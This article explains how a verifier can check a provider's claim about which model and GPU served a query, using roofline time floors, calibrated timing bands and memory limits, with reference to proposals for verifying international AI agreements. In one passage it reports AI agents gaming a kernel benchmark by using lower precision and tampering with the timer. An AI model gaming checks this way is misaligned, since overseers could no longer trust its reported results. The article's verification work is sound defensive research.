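# Checking that a model ran on the declared hardware: calibrated execution bounds as evidence

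## The claim, the parties and the execution trace

A company that sells access to AI models tells a customer that a language model with 8 billion parameters (numbers set by training, also called weights) answered her query on an H100, Nvidia's graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. She receives the answer and a record of the run, but she cannot examine the model or the machine. An inspector who visits the company under some future agreement on AI might be in a similar position, with a longer record and more at stake. Either of them could check the claim by going through the record and testing whether each step took as long, used as much memory and left the same tiny rounding errors as it should have on an H100.

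The party that runs the model and makes the claim is the *provider*. The party that checks it is the *verifier*.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it runs a long sequence of *operators* for each token. An operator is one tensor operation, such as multiplying a vector by a matrix or applying a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. A *kernel* is the GPU program that carries out one operator, or several fused for speed. *ShadowScope* (2025), a proposal for monitoring GPUs through physical side effects of their work, treats the kernel as the smallest unit of execution. A *GPU class* is all the cards of one product model, such as the H100 SXM, and an individual card is one member of its class.

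An *execution trace* lists the operators that ran, in order, with the shapes of their tensors, their times and, in some schemes, their inputs and outputs. An invented but realistic entry for the customer's query would record a vector of 4,096 numbers multiplied by a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, in 16-bit format, in 40 microseconds. A model of this size runs a few hundred such operators per token, so an answer of 300 tokens leaves a trace of very roughly 100,000 entries. Few verifiers will want the full trace for every query, and few providers will want to share it. The provider can instead send a *commitment*, a short cryptographic digest of the trace. If anyone alters an entry afterwards, the digest no longer matches. The commitment fixes the record without revealing it, but a provider can commit to a false trace as easily as to an honest one.

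The verifier compares the trace with a *profile* of the model on the claimed GPU class. For each operator, the profile gives a floor (the shortest time that the card's peak rates allow), a band of times calibrated from runs on known cards, and memory figures.

### Five claims

"An 8-billion-parameter model answered this on an H100" runs together several claims that can be true or false separately.

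- The weights claim: the provider used these weights, and not those of a smaller model or a coarsely rounded copy.
- The computation claim: the declared computation took place, in full, on this input. The right weights can sit in memory while the answer comes out of a cache.
- The class claim: a card of this GPU class did the work.
- The card claim: this physical card did it.
- The exclusivity claim: nothing else ran on the card in the meantime.

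Taken strictly, the computation claim includes the weights claim, because the weights are part of what defines the computation. The card claim entails the class claim if the verifier already knows what the card is. But the other four claims together do not entail exclusivity. They can all be true of an H100 that serves the declared model at a third of its capacity, which leaves plenty of room for *undeclared work*, meaning computation that the trace leaves out.

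API customers mostly need the weights claim. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the standard example of a provider who advertises Llama-3.1-405B but serves the 70-billion-parameter version, or a copy with its weights rounded to 8 bits, and keeps the difference in cost. There is evidence that some disreputable providers do something like this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. It found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three of them in depth. Of 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

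Zhang and colleagues note that a lower score proves that the endpoint does not reproduce the official one, but does not establish why. Even a fingerprint that matches another model supports substitution without proving it or proving intent. The same caution applies to a trace that does not fit the execution bounds. Most API customers probably do not care about the class claim for its own sake, since a correct answer is just as correct when it comes from an older card.

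Buyers of cloud GPUs are in nearly the opposite situation, because they bring their own model and code but cannot see the machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) lists three things these buyers have to take on trust: that the card is of the class on the bill, that it stays the same physical card over time, and that it is located where the provider claims. On some data-centre cards, buyers can check part of this through attestation, a statement signed with a key held in the chip. Attestation is unavailable to them on many rented cards, especially the consumer and workstation cards on commodity marketplaces. So these buyers need the class claim and sometimes the card claim. Exclusivity may also matter if they paid for a whole card.

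Inspectors need to establish more than any other party. They want to know that the declared computation took place and that nothing else did. To establish this they also need the class claim, because the amount of computation a GPU can do in an hour differs greatly between classes.

### Workload checks in proposals for AI agreements

The most detailed account of what inspectors would have to establish comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They divide the problem into four subgoals, and the overall scheme is about as strong as the weakest of them, since a cheat will go for that one:

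1. Declared uses of AI chips are accurate, so that models and outputs came about as the provider declared.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. No large undeclared work runs in known data centres.
4. There are no hidden data centres.

Comparing a trace with a profile is a check on accuracy. It may also help with undeclared work in known data centres, but it doesn't help with the other two.

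For accuracy, Baker and colleagues set out several largely independent methods: certificates that the AI chips themselves sign, devices that log the data passing between chips, partial re-execution of the declared work, and information from staff, through whistleblower programmes or interviews. In partial re-execution the verifier picks random segments of the declared work, runs them again on trusted chips and looks for approximately the same results. This tests what came out. It does not by itself settle what the original run cost, and they name inflated declarations of computing as a separate problem, because inflated declarations would spoil the next step, compute accounting. There the verifier adds up the declared work and asks whether it explains the hours for which the chips were busy. In the simplest version,

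chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that efficient software would reach on that workload. Suppose the declared jobs come to 700 chip-hours and the cards were active for 1,000. The missing 300 could be undeclared work, or they could be slow software. Baker and colleagues recommend a deliberately high estimate of utilisation, which makes the declared work account for fewer hours and so leaves less room to hide. The trouble is how much utilisation varies, from under 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, the hardware and the implementation. They list the modelling of it as an open research problem. A profile that goes operator by operator is, in effect, an attempt to replace that one loose number with many tighter ones. That is an inference from how the formula works; no measurement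 in their paper shows how much tighter the result would be.

Other proposals leave a similar gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that data centres keep a registry of chip activity, have it checked, and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They also note that countries testing each other's models need to know that the right model is under test, which is the weights claim. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to the check described here. It proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to log the graph of operations reported for the chip. The project would begin by precisely timing kernels on several kinds of accelerator, and the paper leaves open whether kernels, power use or timing could corroborate the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster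 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) works at a much larger scale. Its verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the provider must later show that the declared workloads correspond to it. This produces raw evidence of computing use, but someone still has to verify that the computation was correct.

Nearly all of this is design work. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers of their scheme to be open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but adds that nobody has systematically tested them against providers who try to evade them, a gap that matters more with some providers than with others.

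### Careless, covert and determined providers

A careless provider does not intend to deceive. Its scheduler might send the job to an older card when the H100s are full, or an engineer might leave an 8-bit copy of the model in service. The trace will be genuine because nobody has a reason to alter it, so comparing it with the profile is more like quality control than an investigation.

A covert provider cheats when it expects to get away with it. The term comes from cryptography, where *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) defined an adversary between the semi-honest party, who follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, and the malicious party, who will do anything. A covert adversary may break the rules in any way but does not want to be caught. A protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability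 at least ε. Aumann and Lindell had in mind companies and governments for which being caught would be too embarrassing, which seems to describe most commercial providers.

The definition concerns parties who compute jointly on private inputs, so applying it to GPU traces is an analogy, but the arithmetic carries over well enough. If the provider gains g from an undetected cheat and loses L from a detected one, it gains on average from cheating only when (1 − ε)g > εL. Any penalty larger than the gain therefore deters cheating at ε = 1/2, while at ε = 1/10 the penalty has to exceed nine times the gain.

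Aumann and Lindell also noticed that ε has to apply to each attempt to cheat. Someone who cheats one time in a hundred can be caught at most one time in a hundred overall, however good the check. This matters because the natural strategy for a covert provider is to cheat only occasionally. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies that audits an API from its text alone, was built to detect providers that send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. When the substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected it with probability 0.69 or more in 13 of 16 test settings, while flagging honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When the substitute answered a twentieth of requests, the probability of detection fell below one half in 7 of the 16 settings.

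Repeated checks can raise the chance of catching a provider that cheats. If the provider cheats in a fraction ρ of runs, and the check catches a cheated run with probability d, then auditing k randomly chosen runs exposes the cheating with probability 1 − (1 − ρd)^k. For example, if the provider cheats in one run in ten and the check catches half of those, 50 audits expose the cheating with probability 92%. The formula assumes that detection is independent across audited runs. If a substitute always fits the profile, d = 0 and repeated audits cannot detect it.

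A determined provider will spend heavily to deceive, and the usual example is a state. Scher and Thiergart take well-resourced states as their main threat, and ask readers to imagine the United States and China checking each other. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and judged none adequate against a deployer with a state's capabilities. The deployers he considered included those who lie about which model they run. In his earlier survey of hardware mechanisms, Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. Even that lower standard is hard to meet with a record that the provider itself supplies.

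### The argument from the trace

Suppose the verifier finds that the trace fits the profile. Inferring the provider's claim from this finding requires four premises.

**Premise 1:** The trace records the work that was done.

**Premise 2:** Its times are true.

**Premise 3:** The profile is right for that GPU class and software.

**Premise 4:** No other model and device open to the provider would fit as well.

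**Conclusion:** The claimed model ran on the claimed GPU class.

The conclusion covers the weights claim, the class claim and most of the computation claim. It does not establish which card did the work or what else that card was doing.

*Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (2025) presents an early argument of this kind. Its software samples GPU memory and utilisation at intervals of at least a tenth of a second, collects eight such figures into a vector, and measures the distance between the resulting sequence and a reference run. The logic is the same, but the sampling is far coarser, since an H100 serving a small model can run thousands of kernels in a tenth of a second.

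With a careless provider, Premises 1 and 2 come almost free. Against a covert or determined one they carry most of the weight, because a provider who can write any trace it likes can write one that fits. Premises 3 and 4 concern physics and software more than honesty, and it helps to put them in terms of probability. On learning that the trace fits, the verifier should multiply the odds of the claim against some rival explanation by

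P(fit | claim is true) ÷ P(fit | rival is true).

Premise 3 keeps the fraction's numerator high, and Premise 4 keeps its denominator low. If honest runs fit 95% of the time and a substitute fits 5% of the time, a fit multiplies the odds of an honest run over that substitute by 19. If the substitute also fits 95% of the time, the factor is 1 and the verifier learns nothing from the fit. A model with the same architecture but different weights is a likely example of such a substitute, because it performs the same operations on tensors of the same shapes.

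A failure to fit should be weighed the same way. With the first pair of figures, it divides the odds by 19, which is strong evidence against the claim. But suppose the provider has updated its software since the verifier built the profile, and honest runs now miss it 60% of the time. A miss then multiplies the odds by 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, and an inspector who treats it as proof of cheating will accuse many honest providers. Widening the bands until honest runs fit again also lets more substitutes pass.

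## How fast an operator can run on a given GPU

To run an operator, a GPU must fetch numbers from its memory and do arithmetic on them. The manufacturer publishes a maximum rate for each. Dividing the work by these rates gives the shortest time the GPU could take, which is the floor in the verifier's profile. Most of Premise 3 (that the profile is right for the GPU class and software) depends on measurement, but a verifier can calculate the floors from a data sheet.

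The card can fetch data for one part of an operator while it computes another part. At best the two activities overlap completely, and the slower one sets the total time:

time ≥ max(operations ÷ peak rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

Engineers call this the *roofline model*, after the shape of a graph that Williams, Waterman and Patterson published in 2009. Two teams at NVIDIA now apply the formula to GPU code that AI agents write. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show an agent how much faster its kernel could run. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score solutions to 235 kernel problems.

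Which term is larger depends on the operator's *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations it performs per byte it moves. *TileMaxSim* (2026), which describes a fast scoring kernel, compares this intensity with the GPU's *ridge point*, its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. An operator below the ridge point is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up, while one above it is compute-bound.

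### One weight matrix on two cards

The customer's trace recorded a time of 40 microseconds (µs) for multiplying a vector of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix. The matrix holds 58.7 million weights, which take up 117 megabytes in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models.

NVIDIA lists a peak BF16 rate of 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion arithmetic operations per second) for the H100 SXM, marked with an asterisk. According to Tübingen ML Cloud, a computing service that runs these cards, that figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the card skip weights that are zero in a regular pattern. The peak for dense matrices is half that, or 989 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's *a100 datasheet* lists both peaks for the older A100, 312 TFLOP/s for dense matrices and 624 with sparsity. Memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 SXM and 2.04 for the 80 GB A100 SXM.

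Suppose the customer's prompt is 4,096 tokens long. The model processes the tokens together, and each needs one multiplication and one addition per weight. The total is 2 × 4,096 × 58.7 million, or about 4.8 × 10¹¹ operations, which take at least 0.49 milliseconds (ms) on the H100 and 1.54 ms on the A100. Moving the data takes much less time. The weights, inputs and outputs total 268 MB, which the H100 can move in 0.08 ms.

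When the model generates text, its speed is limited instead by how fast the GPU can read the weights from memory. The model generates tokens one at a time because each depends on the one before. For a single token, multiplying by the matrix takes only 117 million operations, or about 0.12 µs of arithmetic on the H100. But the GPU still has to read all 117 MB of weights, which takes at least 35 µs on the H100 and 58 µs on the A100.

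| | H100 SXM | A100 SXM, 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate, dense BF16 | 989 TFLOP/s | 312 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 2.04 TB/s |
| Ridge point | 295 operations per byte | 153 operations per byte |
| Floor for the matrix, 4,096 prompt tokens | 0.49 ms | 1.54 ms |
| Floor for the matrix, one generated token | 35 µs | 58 µs |
| Floor for the whole 8-billion-parameter model, one generated token | 4.8 ms | 7.8 ms |

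The H100 processes the prompt 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but generates tokens only 1.6 times as fast, so the two GPU classes are easier to tell apart during prompt processing. For this matrix, the operation switches from memory-bound to compute-bound at about 325 tokens at a time on the H100 and 160 on the A100.

Generating a single token takes one operation per byte of memory traffic, while the H100's ridge point is 295 operations per byte. Even flawless software would therefore use only 0.34% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. This partly explains the wide spread in utilisation that Baker and colleagues report.

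The 40 µs in the customer's trace is a little above the H100's floor and well below the A100's. An H100 SXM could therefore have done this work in the time stated, but an A100 could not have if it had to read the whole matrix from its main memory.

The name "H100" alone does not determine the floor. NVIDIA also sells the H100 NVL, which has more bandwidth (3.9 TB/s) than the SXM card but a lower peak rate. Its floor for this matrix is 30 µs in generation and 0.58 ms for the prompt, which is lower than the SXM card's in generation but higher for the prompt. Tübingen ML Cloud lists a PCIe version with 2 TB/s, whose floor is 59 µs per generated token, slightly higher than an A100 SXM's. A100 bandwidth also varies. NVIDIA gives 1,935 GB/s for the 80 GB PCIe card, and the 40 GB cards have 1,555 GB/s. If the provider's claim does not name the exact product, the verifier has to use the lowest floor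 among the candidates.

The published rates are also only approximate limits. NVIDIA calculates the A100's peak rates at its boost clock, so a card running above that clock could finish in less time than a floor derived from them. Hari and colleagues scale the peak rates by the clock frequency the card reports. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026), a study of database work on GPUs, measured the frequency while the kernels ran. Those methods suit engineers who control the card, but a verifier who doesn't know the provider's clock should probably assume the highest one the card allows and accept a lower floor. Bandwidth figures vary too. Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan (2024), in *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference*, list 3.43 TB/s for the H100, about 2% more than NVIDIA's specification. It seems prudent to allow a margin of a few per cent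 before accusing a provider.

### From one matrix to a whole answer

The model uses almost all of its weights to generate each token. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 GB. An H100 SXM needs at least 4.8 ms to read them, and an A100 SXM needs at least 7.8 ms. A 300-token answer therefore takes at least 1.4 seconds on the H100 and 2.4 seconds on the A100, not counting the time to process the prompt. A customer without a trace could check this by timing the answer, if she knew that the provider generated her tokens one at a time on a single card.

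The 16 GB figure needs adjusting in both directions. The model begins by looking up each token in a table of vectors, reading just one row per token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the table would take up about 1 GB. If the model uses the table for nothing else, the floor on the H100 drops to about 4.5 ms. A careful verifier would use this lower figure, because the floor should include only data the card has to read.

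To generate each new token, the GPU also has to read the key-value cache, which stores numbers for every earlier token in the conversation. If a model has 32 layers that each store 2,048 16-bit numbers per token, each token of context adds 131 kilobytes to what the GPU reads. A context of 4,096 tokens adds only 0.16 ms to the H100's floor, but a context of 100,000 tokens adds 3.9 ms and nearly doubles it. A profile therefore needs a floor for each context length.

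### Memory capacity and energy

A card also has a fixed amount of memory, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on time. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB in BF16, so it cannot fit on one H100 SXM with 80 GB or one H100 NVL with 94 GB. NVIDIA markets the NVL for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but as a pair of cards with 188 GB in total.

A provider might reply that its single H100 fetches the missing 60 GB from the server's main memory as needed. NVIDIA gives 128 GB/s for that connection, so each pass through the weights would take at least 0.47 seconds, compared with 42 ms if all the weights fitted in the GPU's memory.

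Memory capacity could expose the substitution that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes. Llama-3.1-405B needs 810 GB in BF16, but a server with eight H100 SXM cards has only 640 GB of GPU memory. If a provider claims to serve the 16-bit model entirely from GPU memory on one such server, the claim is false regardless of its timings. An 8-bit copy would need 405 GB and fit comfortably.

A small model's weights leave plenty of memory free, but the key-value cache can fill it. An H100 SXM has 64 GB left after loading 16 GB of weights, enough for about 488,000 tokens of context at 131 kilobytes per token. A trace showing one card handling 64 conversations of 10,000 tokens at once would exceed that limit, unless the conversations share text or the provider stores the cache in fewer bits.

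Training a model takes far more memory than storing its weights. Lee and colleagues tried to train GPT2-Large, which has 774 million parameters, on four A100 cards with 40 GB each. With 16 examples per step, they ran out of memory under all three ways of dividing the work, although the weights take up only about 3 GB in 32-bit numbers. Four H100s completed the same runs. The A100 failures are weaker evidence of a hard memory limit than the 405B example, because software that used memory more efficiently might have fitted the training onto those cards. A hard bound should therefore count only data that has to be in memory at once.

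Energy adds a limit of the same form as the others:

time ≥ energy that the work needs ÷ maximum power.

NVIDIA rates the H100 SXM at up to 700 watts and the A100 SXM at up to 400. The data sheets don't give the energy per operation, so the verifier would have to measure this floor rather than derive it. An H100 SXM running at its full 989 TFLOP/s on 700 watts has only 0.71 picojoules available per operation, which must also cover everything else on the card. The H100 NVL has 84% of the SXM's peak rate but at most 57% of its power, which leaves at most 0.48 picojoules per operation. Both cards use the same generation of chip, so the NVL probably falls further short of its peak rate in long, heavy runs. Lin and colleagues list power limits and heat among the reasons real kernels may not reach the bound. Independent power readings could also help where timings are in doubt, since a card that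 draws little power for an hour probably did not do heavy arithmetic during that time.

### What lowers the floor

Reading the weights once takes at least 4.8 ms, but one read can produce many tokens because providers normally batch requests, processing tokens for several customers together. With a batch of 64, the H100 reads the 16 GB once and produces 64 tokens in a little over 4.8 ms (long contexts add more). A verifier who assumed a full read for each token would expect over 300 ms and reject an honest provider's trace as impossible, so the trace has to state the batch size. Each customer in the batch still waits at least 4.8 ms between tokens.

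Speculative decoding removes even that guarantee. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If a pass yields four tokens on average, the floor falls to 1.2 ms per token, plus the draft model's time.

The generation floor is also lower if the card has fewer bytes to read. An 8-bit copy of the model occupies 8 GB, which halves the floor to 2.4 ms. The H100 also does 8-bit floating-point arithmetic at twice its 16-bit rate, so the prompt floor halves too. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts. If a token uses 2 billion of 8 billion 16-bit weights, the card reads 4 GB and the generation floor is 1.2 ms. The saving shrinks in a large batch, because different tokens use different experts and the card has to read most of them. The memory bound stays the same if the whole model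 is kept on the card.

Four H100s can also split an ordinary model. Each reads a quarter of the weights at the same time, so the minimum time per token is again 1.2 ms, plus the time to exchange results. Speculative decoding, a mixture of experts or four GPUs could therefore each explain a token every 1.2 ms. A customer cannot tell whether that time is suspicious until the provider declares which it used.

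On-chip caches make the floor less reliable, especially for a single operator. Lee and colleagues report that the last cache before main memory holds 50 MB on the H100 and 40 MB on the A100. If an A100 already had 40 MB of the 117 MB matrix in its cache, it would need to fetch only 77 MB, which takes 38 µs instead of 58 µs, so the 40 µs in the customer's trace would no longer rule out an A100. This is unlikely in ordinary serving, because the card reads about 16 GB of other data between two uses of the same matrix. But software can fetch part of the next matrix while it finishes the current operator, which makes one entry in the trace look faster and another look slower.

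Adding up a whole pass removes most of this problem, because the cache can save at most 50 MB out of 16,000 MB, or 0.3%. This suggests that the verifier should base a serious accusation on the total for a pass and use the individual entries to locate the discrepancy.

Fused kernels have a similar effect, because they keep intermediate results on the chip instead of writing them to memory and reading them back. Lee and colleagues found that fusion cut the time for GPT2-Large, at a batch size of 4, from 215 ms to 175 ms on an H100, and from 1,276 ms to 887 ms on the L4, a smaller card with much less bandwidth. If the verifier adds up the floors of separate operators while the provider fuses them, the total will be too high. Lin and colleagues avoid this by counting only the bytes that remain after fusion. For one multiplication fused with the addition that follows, their tool counts about 126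 MB of traffic and derives a floor of 0.06 ms on NVIDIA's newer B200.

Some arithmetic may be unnecessary. On an A100, sparsity doubles the peak rate if the weights have zeros in the right pattern. Other savings depend on values that the trace may not include. Lin and colleagues say their tool uses only the shapes of tensors, so it misses gains from compression or repeated data. In a public set of kernel problems, Hari and colleagues found one whose answer was zero for every input. AI agents often noticed this and skipped the matrix multiplication, so their answers were correct but far too fast. A floor therefore bounds the time for the declared computation, but there may be a faster way to get the same answer.

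Other refinements raise the floor. The simple formula assumes that the card reads each number from memory once, but if the on-chip memory is too small for the data, the card has to read some of it again. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* adds a limit on instructions per second, which matters for kernels that do little floating-point arithmetic. A kernel reaches that limit at 44 instructions per unit of memory traffic on an L4, but at only 8.3 on the GH200, which has much faster memory. A higher floor lets the verifier refute more false claims, but it relies on more assumptions about the provider's software, so the simple formula may be better in a dispute.

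### Too fast and too slow

Suppose a trace shows an H100 SXM completing one pass through the 8-billion-parameter model in 3 ms, in BF16. The card would have had to read its memory at 5.3 TB/s, but its maximum is 3.35 TB/s, so something in the record must be false. The card might have run an 8-bit copy of the model, it might have been faster than an H100, or the clock might have been wrong. If the verifier has good grounds to trust the clock and either the declared hardware class or the description of the work, she can conclude that the other is false.

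Engineers already use floors in roughly this way. Hari and colleagues flag any kernel that runs more than 10% faster than the floor, a margin that allows for measurement noise. For the customer's matrix on an H100, this rule would flag any time below about 32 µs. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the floor as a reason to check both the kernel and their own calculation of the floor, which is good practice for verifiers too.

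Their results also show why the two conditions matter. Lin and colleagues used several kinds of automated check and rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total, for gaming the benchmark. The most common method was computing in a lower precision (6.4% of submissions), so that the work differed from the description. The second most common was interfering with the timer (3.3%). The agents were trying to improve their scores and had no inspector to deceive, but a dishonest provider could exploit the same two weaknesses. Lin and colleagues could read the agents' code and rerun it, which a verifier with only a trace cannot do.

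A pass that takes 8 ms is much harder to interpret. It is close to the best that an A100 SXM could do, so the provider may have used that older card. But any H100 could also take 8 ms if it were hot, short of power or shared with another user, or if the provider's software were inefficient. SemiAnalysis' *Run any model on any GPU*, a public collection of speed tests, lists the software, model and GPU behind each result.

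Lee and colleagues' training runs show how much speed can vary for innocent reasons. Four H100s took 195 ms for one training step of GPT2-Large when each card processed its own share of the examples, but 638 ms when the cards held successive parts of the model and had to wait for one another. Four A100s took 452 ms when each card processed its own share of the examples. A verifier who assumed that H100 servers are always faster than A100 servers would therefore have misidentified the hardware in the 638 ms and 452 ms runs.

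So a run time below the floor can refute a claim, while one above an upper limit only makes the claim less likely. A smaller model or an 8-bit copy tends to run too fast, and the verifier can catch it if its time falls below the floor, unless the provider waits before reporting. An older card tends to run too slowly, which gives the verifier only the weaker evidence. People who rent GPUs have most reason to fear this substitution, where they get an older card than the one on the bill.

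Inspectors are somewhat better able to catch inflated declarations. A provider that claims to have generated a billion tokens on H100s, one at a time, has claimed at least 1,300 card-hours of work. If the cards were active for a total of only 1,000 hours, the declaration is false. But a provider that pads its declaration by less, so that the claimed work still fits into the hours available, will pass this test. To catch smaller padding, inspectors need to know how long the work actually takes. Lee and colleagues found that the roofline formula alone missed measured inference times by 31% on average, so inspectors have to time runs on known cards.

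## Calibrating a profile for a GPU class

Premise 3, that the profile is right, now depends on how carefully the verifier times those known cards.

### From cards to bands

The verifier must first specify the GPU product, power limit, driver, mathematical libraries, serving software, number format and model that the profile describes, because all of these affect which kernels run and how fast. She then picks the cards to test. A sensible sample would come from several production batches and data centres, and would include cards that have spent a few years in warm conditions.

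*PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), a model of how training times vary on large clusters, pools timings that share a signature, meaning the same kernel and the same tensor dimensions. This would suit the customer's 8-billion-parameter model. Its layers all have the same structure, so a few hundred operators per token reduce to perhaps a dozen signatures at any one batch size.

On a busy server, the batch size changes constantly and the context grows with every token. The verifier can't time every combination, but she can time a grid of them and interpolate, though times don't always rise smoothly between the points. A GPU splits each kernel into blocks of threads and distributes them among its processors. An H100 has 132 processors, so if each takes one block at a time, 132 equal blocks finish in one round but 133 need two. *Local Zero-Shot Latency Prediction for Low-End GPUs*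 (Geimer, Fiz and Stripelis, 2026) reports steps of this kind in the time one large convolution took on cards with different numbers of processors. Asking the provider to pad its batches up to the sizes on the grid would be safer than interpolating between batch sizes.

Before timing anything, the verifier runs the model and discards the results, because a card that has just started is still loading code and warming up. Geimer and colleagues do this, then keep the fastest of ten timed windows. That works for finding each card's best speed, but a band needs the whole spread. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) runs each of its tests for at least ten minutes to put the hardware under steady stress. A card that answers one query every few minutes may never get that hot, so the calibration should include cool cards. Otherwise, the band's lower limit may be too high.

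She then times each signature repeatedly and sets limits at chosen percentiles, such as the 1st and the 99th. A thousand timings leave only about ten above the 99th percentile, so the upper limit she sets from them will actually exclude somewhere between 0.5% and 1.7% of honest times, even if the timings are independent.

The profile also needs to be tested on cards that weren't used to make it, because repeated runs on one card can't show how much cards of the same class vary. Suppose speed has a standard deviation of 2% across cards of one class and 1% across repeated runs on a single card. (These figures are invented, but within the range that researchers have measured.) A verifier who calibrates on one typical card will set her 99th-percentile limit 2.3% above that card's mean time. On a genuine card that is 2% slower, 37% of operators will exceed the limit.

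Published tests don't always leave out whole cards. Golden and colleagues built their pools from some training steps and predicted the 95th-percentile duration of others. Across 14 workloads, their mean error was 2.3% and their largest was 5.4%. This is good evidence that timings of single operators can add up to the right total. But both sets of steps came from the same training configurations, so the result is weaker evidence about a card that contributed nothing to the pools.

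The number of cards matters as well. If 300 unseen cards all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) check a GPU's training results against recomputation on a trusted processor, within calibrated tolerances. For most of their models, they had only the runs used for calibration, so they do not call the results false-alarm rates. They do estimate a false-alarm rate for one run, which they had specified in advance and left out of the calibration.

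### Why honest times differ

Ujeniya and colleagues run the same compiled programs on every node at a computing centre in Erlangen about once a fortnight. On 304 A100s, the speed of a large matrix multiplication varied by less than 5% between November 2025 and July 2026. A test that mostly reads and writes memory varied by less than 0.05% on 160 A100s and was just as stable on H100s.

Most of the difference comes from changes in clock frequency. Heavy arithmetic can push a card to its power limit, and the card then lowers its clock frequency by an amount that depends on the individual chip and its cooling. The memory test stayed below the power limit, so the clock held steady. For the customer's model, the verifier can hope for tight bands during generation, which is memory-bound, but should expect looser ones during prompt processing. Unfortunately, the H100 and the A100 differ most during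 prompt processing.

Golden and colleagues found more variation in production clusters with tens of thousands of cards. They timed matrix multiplications on 2,944 to 6,808 cards per test, and the times varied between cards by 1.64% to 14.04%, depending on the test. When they ran the same kernel a thousand times on one typical card, the times varied by 0.98% to 6.46%. Clock frequencies on the A100s differed by about 500 MHz, with a corresponding 140-watt difference in power. In one series of a thousand runs, 76% of the frequency changes came from the software's temperature limits.

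They also recorded the mean clock of each of 286,212 H100s at full utilisation, which ranged from about 945 to 1,980 MHz. An H100 at the bottom of that range would need at least 0.94 ms for the matrix in the prompt example, about twice the data-sheet floor but still well below the A100's floor of 1.54 ms. A low clock alone is therefore unlikely to make an H100 SXM look like an A100 in compute-bound work, although a low clock combined with inefficient software might. But variation of this size could easily hide a few per cent of undeclared work.

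Earlier studies found worse outliers. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) collected 18,800 hours of data from five clusters and reported average variation of 8% between supposedly identical cards, with some cards 1.5 times slower than the median. *PAL* (2024), which schedules jobs around such cards, reports average variation of 22% for an image-recognition model but only 1% for PageRank, a program limited mostly by memory. It also reports that slow cards stay slow. A verifier who knows which card did the work could therefore narrow the band, since Ujeniya and colleagues saw less than 1% variation within a single component.

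Heat doesn't affect the speed of all GPUs in the same way. The A100s in Erlangen are air-cooled, and the hotter ones ran slower. The H100s there are water-cooled, and their temperature had no visible relation to their speed, although they too reached their power limit and lowered their clocks. A profile from a water-cooled site might therefore reject correctly declared GPUs at an air-cooled one.

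Ujeniya and colleagues list the Erlangen H100s with 94 GB of memory and 2.41 TB/s of bandwidth, which matches none of the versions described earlier. Such a card would take at least 49 µs to read the customer's matrix, so a verifier who calibrated on it would reject the 40 µs in the customer's trace as impossibly fast for an H100.

Software can affect run time as much as the card does. Libraries select a kernel based on the shapes and the number format, and the selected kernel is sometimes slow. Geimer and colleagues traced one of their larger errors to the machine-learning library PyTorch, which had used an especially slow kernel for two image models at one batch size. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) compares implementations of the same scientific computation. The sustained clocks of two H100 nodes differed by 3.8%. The ratio between the run times of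 two implementations changed by 2.6% between measurement campaigns, which also used different revisions of the code, and the same implementation remained faster. Ratios between operator times may therefore be somewhat steadier than the times themselves, though this is one example.

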